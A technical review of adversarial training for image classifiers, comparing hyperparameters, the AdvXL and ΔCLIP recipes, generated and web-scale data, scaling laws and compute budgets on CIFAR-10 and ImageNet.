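For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues measured 48.5% AutoAttack accuracy with SGD and momentum, 44.0% with Adam and 42.4% with AdamW. Three other variants of SGD scored within 0.3 points of SGD with momentum. The researchers ran Adam and AdamW at only one learning rate, 0.0001, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The preference for SGD seems to carry over to ResNets on ImageNet, where Bai's ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, but it would be a poor guide for newer networks. Bai's DeiT-S did much worse with the ResNet recipe, which included SGD. Singh and colleagues trained all their ConvNeXts and ViTs with AdamW and did not try SGD on them, so their results show that AdamW works well, but not that it is the best choice.

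Gradient clipping multiplies the gradient g by c/‖g‖ whenever its norm exceeds a chosen limit c, so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights too much. Pang and colleagues do not include it in their default settings, and Singh and colleagues do not list it in theirs, so it doesn't appear to be necessary when training starts from clean weights. It is still unknown whether clipping would stabilize the unstable runs that start from random weights.

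### Learning rate and batch size

Rice and colleagues compared five learning-rate schedules on CIFAR-10. Cutting the rate suddenly gave the highest peak robust accuracy. Smoother schedules, including a cosine curve, peaked lower and still led to overfitting. A short schedule can avoid overfitting if it trains the network enough but ends before overfitting begins. In single-step training, a 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the 46.3% peak of a 200-epoch run with sudden cuts.

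For training on ImageNet at radius 4/255, Singh and colleagues used a cosine learning-rate schedule with a peak of 0.001. They did not compare it with a schedule that cuts the rate suddenly, so we can't tell from their results whether the CIFAR-10 ranking holds on ImageNet.

Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training made little difference on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues tried warmups of 10, 15 and 20 epochs, and AutoAttack accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the run without warmup. ImageNet transformers seem more sensitive to this setting. Those trained from random weights under heavy augmentation did better with a slower warmup, although the runs also differed in other ways. Gradually increasing the perturbation radius had little effect on either dataset, adding only 0.7 points to Debenedetti's XCiT on ImageNet.

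A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch. The usual correction is the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. Pang and colleagues tested this rule on a Wide ResNet.

| Batch size | PGD-10 accuracy, learning rate fixed at 0.1 | PGD-10 accuracy, learning rate scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| 128 | 56.6% | – |
| 256 | 52.9% | 56.1% |
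| 512 | 50.2% | 55.5% |

Scaling the learning rate recovered 5.3 of the 6.4 points lost at a batch size of 512. Singh and colleagues used batches of 1,392 images for small models, 1,024 for medium ones and 756 for ConvNeXt-B, and report the same peak learning rate for all of them. They did not vary either setting on its own. Someone with fewer GPUs, and therefore a smaller batch, can start with the scaling rule but should check it in a short run.

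ConvNeXt and ViT don't have batch normalisation's running averages, so one CIFAR-10 setting doesn't apply to them. Pang and colleagues found that using these averages while generating the attack raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and hardly affected robustness.

### TRADES or plain cross-entropy

Standard adversarial training minimises the cross-entropy loss on adversarial images. TRADES, a method by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, separates accuracy from stability:

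$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two such lists are equal and grows as they diverge:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

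The first term of the TRADES loss rewards the correct answer on the clean image. The second penalises any change in the output within the radius, even if the original answer was wrong. A larger β favours robustness over clean accuracy. The weight update processes the clean image as well as the adversarial one, so with K attack steps TRADES takes roughly K + 2 passes per image instead of K + 1. For two steps, that is a third more compute.

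TRADES at first looked like a clear advance on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues found that its published result came from a checkpoint shortly after the first learning-rate cut, and they applied the same early stopping to standard training.

| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy at the robust peak | Robust accuracy, peak | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.1% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
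| TRADES | 84.1% | 55.0% | 49.4% |

With early stopping, cross-entropy beat TRADES on both measures, but the ranking on CIFAR-10 depends on how well each method is tuned. The original TRADES code used a weaker weight decay than Rice's, and Pang and colleagues later retrained TRADES with better settings and reached the best AutoAttack results of the time.

Singh and colleagues used cross-entropy throughout their ImageNet training and did not try TRADES. The nearest evidence comes from logit pairing, which also penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs. On Tiny ImageNet, it added only 0.2 points when all the training images were adversarial. Cross-entropy is the safer default because TRADES takes more compute and does not consistently outperform it even on CIFAR-10.

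### Tests on Imagenette and Tiny ImageNet

Many papers that mention ImageNet use only a reduced version of it, such as Imagenette, which has ten classes, or Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. Comparing settings on these datasets takes less compute, but the results can mislead. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported from such tests that longer training does not help, but Singh and colleagues contradicted this on the full dataset. Mo and colleagues' finding that clean weights from ImageNet-21K were no better a starting point than weights from ImageNet-1K did carry over.

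Recent work still relies on reduced versions of ImageNet. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on correlations between weights and includes Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette among its test datasets. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet to check a theory of when overfitting is harmless.

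Their theory concerns a simplified two-layer transformer. Each artificial image consists of one patch with a class signal μ and several patches of random noise. If the signal is strong enough and the radius τ small enough, the network can fit its adversarial training images almost perfectly and still have a robust test error of at most

$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

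where d is the number of values in a patch, SNR the signal-to-noise ratio and C a constant. The bound weakens as the radius approaches the strength of the signal. It suggests that fitting the training images too closely need not ruin robustness, but photographs do not divide neatly into signal and noise patches, so it can't tell a practitioner when to stop an ImageNet run.

### Verdicts by setting

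| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Recovers up to 8 points | Long runs can lose robustness; cause partly unclear | Carries over |
| Weight decay | Small changes cost up to 7 points | 0.005 and 0.05 equal; 0.5 costs 7 to 20 points | Sensitivity carries over, values do not |
| Label smoothing | +0.7 to +0.8 points | At most 0.2 points either way | Gain does not carry over |
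| Weight averaging | Helps | Little or no effect | Gain does not carry over |
| Optimiser | SGD beats AdamW | AdamW fails for ResNet-50, works for ConvNeXt and ViT | Only for ResNets |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sudden cuts best | Cosine works; no direct comparison | Open |
| Learning-rate warm-up | No clear effect | Seems to matter from random weights | Probably does not carry over |
| Radius warm-up | No clear effect | +0.7 points | Carries over |
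| Batch size | 128 best; scale the learning rate with the batch | 756 to 1,392 work; no direct comparison | Open |
| Gradient clipping | Not in Pang's defaults | Not in Singh's listed settings | Open |
| TRADES | Level with cross-entropy, depending on tuning | Cross-entropy works; no direct comparison | Open |

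## Training on web-scale and generated images

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that extra images raised peak robust accuracy more than any other remedy for robust overfitting. ImageNet-1K has only 1.28 million training images, but web collections hold hundreds of millions of photographs, and image generators can produce an almost unlimited number of new images. Adversarial training on so many images takes a lot of compute, and web photographs come with captions instead of class labels.

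### Small images first, full size later

The two-stage recipe that Wang and colleagues used to compare ViT with ConvNeXt is called AdvXL. For a ViT-B on ImageNet-1K it works as follows:

1. Shrink every image to 112×112 pixels.
2. Train from random weights for 200 epochs with a single PGD step of 4/255, using RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix.
3. Switch to 224×224 pixels and three PGD steps, and train for another 20 epochs.

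In the first stage, each image takes two forward-backward passes at reduced size, which together use half the compute of one full-size pass. Training at full size with three attack steps takes four full-size passes per image, or eight times as much compute.

The second stage is short but takes a large share of the compute. Wang and colleagues give its length as 20 epochs in one place and as 38.4 million images, or 30 epochs, in another. The second stage therefore takes 80 or 120 full-size passes per training image, compared with 100 for the whole first stage. The two stages total 180 or 220 passes, more than the 150 in Singh and colleagues' 50-epoch runs with two attack steps.

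### What each shortcut costs

Wang and colleagues compared resizing with two ways of deleting patches. Random masking removes patches from all over the image, and block masking keeps one large connected block. All the networks below are ViT-Bs that also went through the second stage.

| Input in the first stage | First-stage compute | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 224×224 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
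| Resized to 160×160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Half the patches masked, block | 0.5 | 72.3% | 52.0% |
| Half the patches masked, random | 0.5 | 72.0% | 51.9% |
| Resized to 112×112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Three quarters masked, block | 0.25 | 70.6% | 49.3% |
| Three quarters masked, random | 0.25 | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| Resized to 96×96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

Resizing images to cut compute to a quarter lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, while random masking at the same compute lowered it by 8.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that resizing loses the least information, since a smaller image still shows the whole object. Shrinking images below 112 pixels saved little more compute and lowered robust accuracy by another 2.6 points.

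The compute figures appear to cover only the first stage. With the second stage included, the 112-pixel run takes about 40% of the full-size run's compute by the usual rule, not 25%.

The number of attack steps mattered much less in the first stage, where these runs all used 112-pixel images, than in the second.

| Steps in the first stage | Steps in the second stage | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
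| 1 | No second stage | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |

Using two or three attack steps instead of one in the long first stage lowered clean accuracy without changing robust accuracy. One step is therefore the obvious choice, and it halves the first-stage compute compared with three. The network trained with never more than one attack step still scored 50.6% under PGD-20, so catastrophic overfitting did not occur in that run.

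The second stage raised robust accuracy by 13.2 points. A second stage with only one attack step accounted for 11.3 of these, and two further steps added 1.9. Most of the gain therefore came from the full-size images and the extra epochs, although Wang and colleagues describe the move to a stronger attack as an equal part of the method. They also report, without giving figures, that using the same compute for a longer first stage gave much worse results, which suggests that image size was the main cause.

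For networks first trained at 160 pixels, the second stage raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 53.9% but clean accuracy only from 74.4% to 74.7%. Training at full size seems to matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy.

### Captions in place of class labels

AdvXL uses part of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images, to make use of web photographs. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training makes these vectors similar for matching pictures and captions and dissimilar for mismatched ones.

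Wang and colleagues took a text encoder that had already been through such training and froze its weights. They then trained only the image encoder, using the contrastive loss:

$$L=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here n is the batch size, u_i is the vector of image i and v_i is the vector of its caption, both scaled to length 1. The learned temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image i from the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for caption i.

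The first half of this loss is ordinary cross-entropy with the captions in the batch as the classes and the frozen text vectors as the weights of the classifier's last layer. The classes and weights change with each batch, whereas with a fixed list of labels they would stay the same.

The attack changes only the pixels. It searches within the radius for the δ that raises the contrastive loss most, which moves the image's vector away from its caption's vector and towards those of other captions. Suppose a batch has three captions, τ is 0.05, and an image's dot products are 0.30 with the right caption and 0.20 and 0.10 with the others. The right caption then gets a probability of 87%. If the attack swaps the first two values, it falls to 12%.

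The choice of text encoder hardly affects robustness. A ViT-L trained on LAION-400M scored between 62.2% and 62.3% under PGD-20 with three sizes of encoder. A frozen encoder also adds little compute, because neither the attack nor the weight updates need gradients for its weights.

### Model size, data and length of training

Wang and colleagues then scaled up the model, the dataset and the number of images shown in training. Besides LAION-400M, they used DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned images selected from a pool of 12.8 billion. The second stage of every run used 38.4 million images at 224×224. That equals 30 epochs of ImageNet-1K, and all the models had ImageNet-1K in their training data, so this stage probably used its labelled images.

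| Model | Data beyond ImageNet-1K | First-stage images | Compute (10¹⁰ GFLOPs) | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 0.5 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 1.7 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 5.7 | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 1.7 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 3.4 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
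| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 8.1 | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 8.8 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 38.6 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

**Model size.** Replacing ViT-L with ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet-1K alone, but 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and a longer schedule. Clean accuracy rose by almost two points in both cases, so with ImageNet-1K alone the larger model improved mostly on clean images. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models need larger training sets. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since ViT-H used two attack steps in the first stage while ViT-L used one, and ViT-H trained on ImageNet-21K at a different image size, 84×84 pixels.

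Adding ImageNet-21K to ViT-L's training raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points with the same number of images shown and the same compute. The 256 million images shown in the first stage amount to 200 passes through ImageNet-1K, but only about 20 through the roughly 13 million images in ImageNet-21K. New images therefore helped more than repeated ones, even though most of the new images show things outside the 1,000 test classes.

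Training ViT-L three times as long on ImageNet-21K added another 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues had seen diminishing returns when they trained it longer on ImageNet-1K.

The web-scale runs changed several things at once. ViT-H scored 7.7 points higher with DataComp-1B than with ImageNet-21K, but it also saw 6.5 times as many images. No run used LAION-400M and DataComp-1B under the same conditions, so these results can't separate the effect of a collection's quality from that of its size. Wang and colleagues report no sign of saturation at 5.12 billion images, but they trained only one ViT-H on DataComp-1B, which isn't enough to show whether the gains are leveling off.

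In the table, a ViT-L with 2.56 billion web images was 1.7 points more robust than a ViT-H with 789 million images from ImageNet-21K, for almost the same compute. Someone with abundant data should probably train a ViT-L for longer before moving to a ViT-H.

### The billion-weight model

The largest AdvXL models went through a third training stage, with 6.4 million images at 336×336 pixels. ViT-H reached 69.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. ViT-g, with about a billion weights, reached 71.0%, which was 11.4 points above the previous record, set by Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. ViT-g's robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks also rose sharply.

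Training ViT-g took 63.4 × 10¹⁰ GFLOPs, 12 times as much as Swin-L and 60% more than ViT-H. Its robust accuracy was 1.2 points higher than ViT-H's, and their clean accuracy was the same, at 83.9%. Wang and colleagues have released the weights of both models.

The larger images may explain a small part of the lead. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L improved from 57.7% to 59.4% when tested at 320×320 pixels instead of 224×224, with no further training.

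Wang and colleagues estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much compute as they used. By the usual rule, three attack steps on all 5.12 billion images would multiply the compute by about nine at 224×224 pixels and 19 at 336×336, so they presumably assumed the larger size.

The paper lists ViT-H as having 304 million weights, which is almost certainly the figure for ViT-L. A transformer block of width D has about 12D² weights. ViT-L has 24 blocks of width 1,024, which gives 302 million, and ViT-H has 32 blocks of width 1,280, which gives 629 million. The compute totals support this, since they imply that a pass through ViT-H takes about 2.7 times as much computation as one through ViT-L. ViT-H's smaller patches explain a factor of only 1.3, and about twice as many weights would explain the rest. Estimates of memory or running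 time based on the printed figure will be about half of what ViT-H needs.

### Robustness without ImageNet labels

Two members of the AdvXL group later extended the approach to CLIP itself. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained ΔCLIP, a robust image encoder of ViT-H size, entirely on DataComp-1B. Half of its captions came from the web and a captioning model wrote the other half. The text encoder was again frozen during adversarial training, and the loss also included a captioning task. Training had three stages:

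| Image size | Attack steps | Radius | Images | Equivalent full-size passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion | 3.8 billion |
| 224×224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million | 2.0 billion |
| 336×336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million | 1.4 billion |

The last column is calculated using the compute rule. Its total is about three times that of AdvXL's ViT-H, and the two shorter stages make up almost half of the column's total. The run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

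ΔCLIP classifies ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet labels. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model picks the class whose vector best matches the image. The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP and with TeCoA and FARE, two methods that adapt OpenAI's model through brief adversarial training on ImageNet. For those two methods, the table shows the more robust version. Robust accuracy is measured at 4/255 on 1,000 images per dataset, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

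| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | ImageNet-V2, robust | Stanford Cars, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 30.6% | 8.5% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.3% | 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 49.4% | 88.0% |

OpenAI's CLIP was trained on 400 million images and has no robustness at this radius, so large amounts of data do not replace adversarial training. More data helps a little against milder disturbances, such as random noise, masks and image corruptions. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models against such disturbances and found that ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2% on average.

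The gap between ΔCLIP and the adapted models is widest on Stanford Cars, a set of car photographs that has little in common with ImageNet. *Double Visual Defense* attributes this to overfitting, since TeCoA and FARE are trained on adversarial examples made only from ImageNet images. ΔCLIP is also a larger network and takes larger images as input, which must explain some of its lead.

ΔCLIP's 60.0% is about ten points below the result for AdvXL's ViT-H, which, unlike ΔCLIP, trained on ImageNet labels. The tests used different images and attacks, but a gap this large suggests that labelled ImageNet images still help when ImageNet is the target.

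*Double Visual Defense* also trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on adversarial images. Training crashed when LLaVA used an ordinary CLIP encoder and succeeded when it used ΔCLIP. Clean initialisation worked well for Singh and colleagues' classifiers, but this result suggests that it may not work for every task.

### Scaling laws for generated images on CIFAR-10

Researchers have studied generated images most closely on CIFAR-10, where real training images are scarce. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) showed that training on images from a better generator makes a classifier more robust. Their classifiers set records on RobustBench without using any real images beyond CIFAR-10.

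Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much model size, number of images and image quality each contribute. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using ten PGD steps at 8/255 and the TRADES loss. They measured image quality by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Their generators ranged from 35.5 down to 1.65. One of their formulas for the loss under attack can be written as:

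$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third term remains no matter how large the model and dataset become. Only better images can reduce it, and they cannot bring it below E.

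For good generators, as compute grows, the formula recommends increasing the model size N and the amount of training data D at about the same rate. For the worst generator, a simpler fit put more of the compute into the model, because additional poor images help little. In that fit, N grew as compute to the power 0.73 and D as compute to the power 0.27.

By this standard, the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights and 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.6%. The group's best network used more compute and reached 73.7%.

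The formula also predicts a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current data-centre GPUs. This estimate extrapolates over many orders of magnitude, since their experiments used somewhat more than 10²² operations in total.

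The ceiling may come from the test rather than the networks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified. By the team's criterion, 727 were no longer recognisable as their labelled class. If people can classify all the other images in the test set, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. But only three people judged the images, and the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people.

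Bartoldson and colleagues left transformers on ImageNet to future work. AdvXL's results agree with the general pattern they found: ViT-H needed more data before its size helped, and at equal compute a smaller model trained on more images did better. The constants Bartoldson and colleagues fitted should not be carried over to this setting, because they come from Wide ResNets trained on tiny images at twice the perturbation radius.

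### Generated images on ImageNet

Earlier work on ordinary, non-adversarial training gives reason to expect less from generated images on ImageNet. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training* (2024) found that generated images scale almost as well as real ones for CLIP training but much worse for supervised classifiers, mainly because text-to-image generators cannot draw some of the required concepts. If a generator draws a particular bird species incorrectly, producing more images of it will not correct the error.

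Generated images can also be too similar to one another. *Diversify, Don't Fine-Tune* (2023) describes an earlier project in which a ResNet-50 performed worse than one trained only on real images once the generated set exceeded four times the size of ImageNet. That project had fine-tuned its generator on ImageNet, which probably made the images too alike. When subjects and backgrounds were deliberately varied, accuracy kept improving as the generated set grew to six times ImageNet's size.

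In the abstract of *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet-1K, half a point above AdvXL's ViT-g. On 5,000 test images, that lead would be 27 images.

Wu and colleagues also observed what they call loss oscillation, which led to adversarial overfitting, and proposed strategies to reduce it. Robust accuracy also fluctuated in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run with extra images, so it is sensible to check robust accuracy on held-out images frequently when training on generated data too.

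The abstract does not specify the generator, the number of images, the model size or the remedy for the oscillation. It attributes the result to both generated data and larger models, so the headline figure does not show how much the generated images contributed. The result makes generated images a serious alternative to web photographs, but the abstract gives too little detail to build a recipe from.

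### Resemblance to the test images

Large generated datasets may raise test scores because their images resemble the test images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the features a network computes from each image and found that generated training images are more similar to the test images than the original training images are. The test images with the closest matches also benefited most. Training on a small fraction of the generated images, such as the 1% most similar to the test set, could give about the same robustness as training on all of them.

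Even a generator that has never seen the test images will produce some pictures close to each of them by chance, if it produces enough from the same distribution. Pan and colleagues argue that the resulting scores overestimate how well robustness generalises. Their concern applies most directly to CIFAR-10, where the leading models train on generated sets thousands of times larger than the original.

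It is debatable whether this counts as an unfair advantage. A huge set of real photographs from the same source would also contain close neighbours of the test images, and the purpose of adding data is to cover the distribution better. The experiment with the most similar 1% shows that a few images close to the test images can produce most of the score, but it uses the test set to choose them, which no legitimate training run does. The score could still be a poor guide to performance on pictures from a different source.

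Web data raise the same worry more directly for ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so a web collection could include exact copies of test images, with captions that name the object. The DataComp team removed near-duplicates of images in common test sets, including ImageNet's, from its pool, but such filters can miss altered copies. Wang and colleagues don't report doing their own check for test images in AdvXL's training data.

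Copies of test images in the training data are unlikely to explain most of AdvXL's lead. If each copy helps only with the test image it duplicates, the training data would need copies of at least 570 of the 5,000 test images (11.4%) to account for the whole gap between ViT-g and Swin-L.

ΔCLIP's results on ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, offer some further reassurance that its robustness doesn't depend on copies of the original test images. A model that relied on such copies should lose unusually much accuracy on the new set. ΔCLIP's robust accuracy fell by 10.6 points, compared with 11.9 for TeCoA and 12.1 for FARE. However, all three models were trained on web images at some point, and the web may also contain the photographs in ImageNet-V2.

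A better check would be to search DataComp-1B for close matches to the ImageNet test images, then score the released AdvXL models separately on the test images without matches. This would require no new training.

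## Putting a recipe together for a given compute budget

The compute for a training run is the number of images shown, times the passes each image takes, times the work in one pass:

$$C=n\,(K+1)\,F$$

On ImageNet-1K, n is the number of epochs times 1.28 million. K is the number of attack steps, and F is the compute for one forward pass in GFLOPs. Wang and colleagues published compute totals for several earlier recipes, which can be used to check the formula. These totals, and all compute figures in the rest of this section, are in units of 10¹⁰ GFLOPs.

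| Model | Images shown | Attack steps | GFLOPs per pass | Formula | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 128 million | 3 | 25.7 | 1.32 | 1.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | 320 million | 3 | 15.97 | 2.04 | 2.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 384 million | 3 | 15.38 | 2.36 | 2.4 |
| Swin-B | 384 million | 3 | 15.5 | 2.38 | 2.4 |
| ViT-B | 384 million | 2 | 17.58 | 2.03 | 2.7 |

The formula matches every row except the last. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the ViT-B in that row with two attack steps, but the published total matches three steps, so that total is probably a third too high.

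If the image size changes during training, each stage s needs its own term, with r_s for the image width in pixels:

$$C=F\sum_s n_s\,(K_s+1)\left(\frac{r_s}{224}\right)^2$$

AdvXL's ViT-g processed 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels with two attack steps, then 38.4 million at 224 and 6.4 million at 336, presumably with three steps each. This is equivalent to 2.37 billion passes at 224 pixels, 91% of them in the first stage. Dividing the published total of 63.4 × 10^19 FLOPs by that gives 267 GFLOPs per pass. This is plausible for a network that applies about a billion weights to each of 256 patches, if a multiplication and the addition after it count as one operation.

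### Three budgets

The small budget below is enough to train a ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem for 50 epochs, using two attack steps. The medium budget is enough for a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, trained for 250 epochs with three steps. The large budget is enough to train a ViT-g. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Budget | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Compute per extra point of robust accuracy | Estimated time on eight V100 GPUs |
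|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.09 | 69.1% | 47.5% | – | 19 hours |
| Medium | 2.04 | 75.2% | 56.3% | 0.22 | 18 days |
| Large | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% | 4.2 | 18 months |

The times are rough estimates. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a 300-epoch Swin-B run takes about three weeks on eight V100s. If that figure is for three-step adversarial training, one V100 performs about 6 million GFLOPs an hour. At that speed, ViT-g would need about 4,500 GPU-days, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' remark that training at this scale takes thousands of GPU-days.

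Between the small and medium budgets, each extra point of robust accuracy takes as much compute as two and a half small runs. Between the medium and large budgets, it takes as much as two medium runs, which is 19 times the compute per point in the first interval. Robust accuracy still rose faster per doubling of compute in the second interval, by 3.0 points compared with 1.9 in the first. This is probably because the large run also added more than a billion new images, so training on ImageNet-1K alone is unlikely to match that rate.

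These totals leave out clean pretraining. The public ConvNeXt weights come from 300 epochs of ordinary training, which takes about 0.17 for the T model and 0.59 for the B model. Training the new stem adds 0.06 and 0.10. With both included, the small recipe takes 0.32 instead of 0.09, and the medium recipe takes 2.7, more than the 2.4 for the ConvNeXt-B that Liu and colleagues trained without pre-trained weights. Clean initialisation therefore saves compute at the medium budget only because the weights can be downloaded. The total for ViT-g leaves out training its text encoder.

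### Larger networks before longer training

Several published runs fall between the three budgets. The compute figures for the 50-epoch and two-step runs come from the formula, and the others are Wang and colleagues' totals.

| Model | Starting weights | Epochs | Attack steps | Compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Clean | 50 | 2 | 0.09 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S with ConvStem | Clean | 50 | 2 | 0.17 | 52.4% |
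| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | Clean | 50 | 2 | 0.31 | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem | Clean | 300 | 2 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
| RobArch-L | Random | 100 | 3 | 1.3 | 48.9% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | Clean | 250 | 2 | 1.5 | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | Clean | 100 | 3 | 1.8 | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem | Clean | 250 | 3 | 2.0 | 56.3% |
| ViT-B | Random | 300 | 2 | 2.0 | 53.5% |
| Swin-L | Random | 300 | 3 | 5.3 | 59.6% |
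| ViT-H, web images | Random | – | 2, then 3 | 39.6 | 69.8% |
| ViT-g, web images | Random | – | 2, then 3 | 63.4 | 71.0% |

Most of the gain from the small to the medium budget comes from the larger network. Replacing ConvNeXt-T with ConvNeXt-B, while keeping 50 epochs and two steps, adds 6.9 of the 8.8 points for 11% of the extra compute. The longer schedule and third step use the other 89% and add 1.9 points. A 50-epoch ConvNeXt-S also beats a 300-epoch ConvNeXt-T by almost three points with a third of the compute. Training a small network for a long time makes sense mainly when the finished model has to be small, for example to run on a phone.

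ConvNeXt-L with a ConvStem reached 57.7% after 100 epochs, 1.4 points more than the medium recipe, with slightly less training compute. However, it needs about twice as much compute per image at inference. The appendix by Singh and colleagues has no separate settings for it, so a sensible starting point would be the medium settings below with 100 epochs and a ten-epoch warm-up, which they used for other runs of that length.

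At the top of the table, ViT-H is a better choice than ViT-g because the last 1.2 points each take 19.8 units of compute, or about ten medium runs. Few groups have that much compute, and the instructions in the AdvXL repository from Wang and colleagues cover testing but not training, so most people are better off starting from the released weights than repeating the run.

### Complete settings for the small and medium budgets

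The settings come from Singh and colleagues' appendix, except where the notes below the table explain otherwise.

| Setting | Small: ConvNeXt-T | Medium: ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Stem | Two 3×3 convolutions with stride 2; 48 and 96 channels | Three convolutions, the first two with stride 2; 64, 96 and 128 channels |
| After each stem convolution | Layer normalisation, GELU | Same |
| Clean weights in timm | convnext_tiny.fb_in1k | convnext_base.fb_in1k |
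| Ordinary training with the new stem | 100 epochs | 50 epochs |
| Adversarial training | 50 epochs | 250 epochs |
| Image size | 224×224 | Same |
| Training attack | APGD, 2 steps | APGD, 3 steps |
| Norm and radius | ℓ∞, 4/255 | Same |
| Attack step size | Set by APGD | Same |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on adversarial images | Same |
| Optimiser | AdamW, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 | Same |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | Same |
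| Peak learning rate | 0.001 | Same |
| Learning-rate schedule | Linear rise to epoch 10, then cosine decay | Linear rise to epoch 20, then cosine decay |
| Batch size | 1,392 | 756 |
| Basic augmentation | Random crops | Same |
| RandAugment | 2 distortions, magnitude 9, probability 0.5 | Same |
| MixUp strength | 0.8 | Same |
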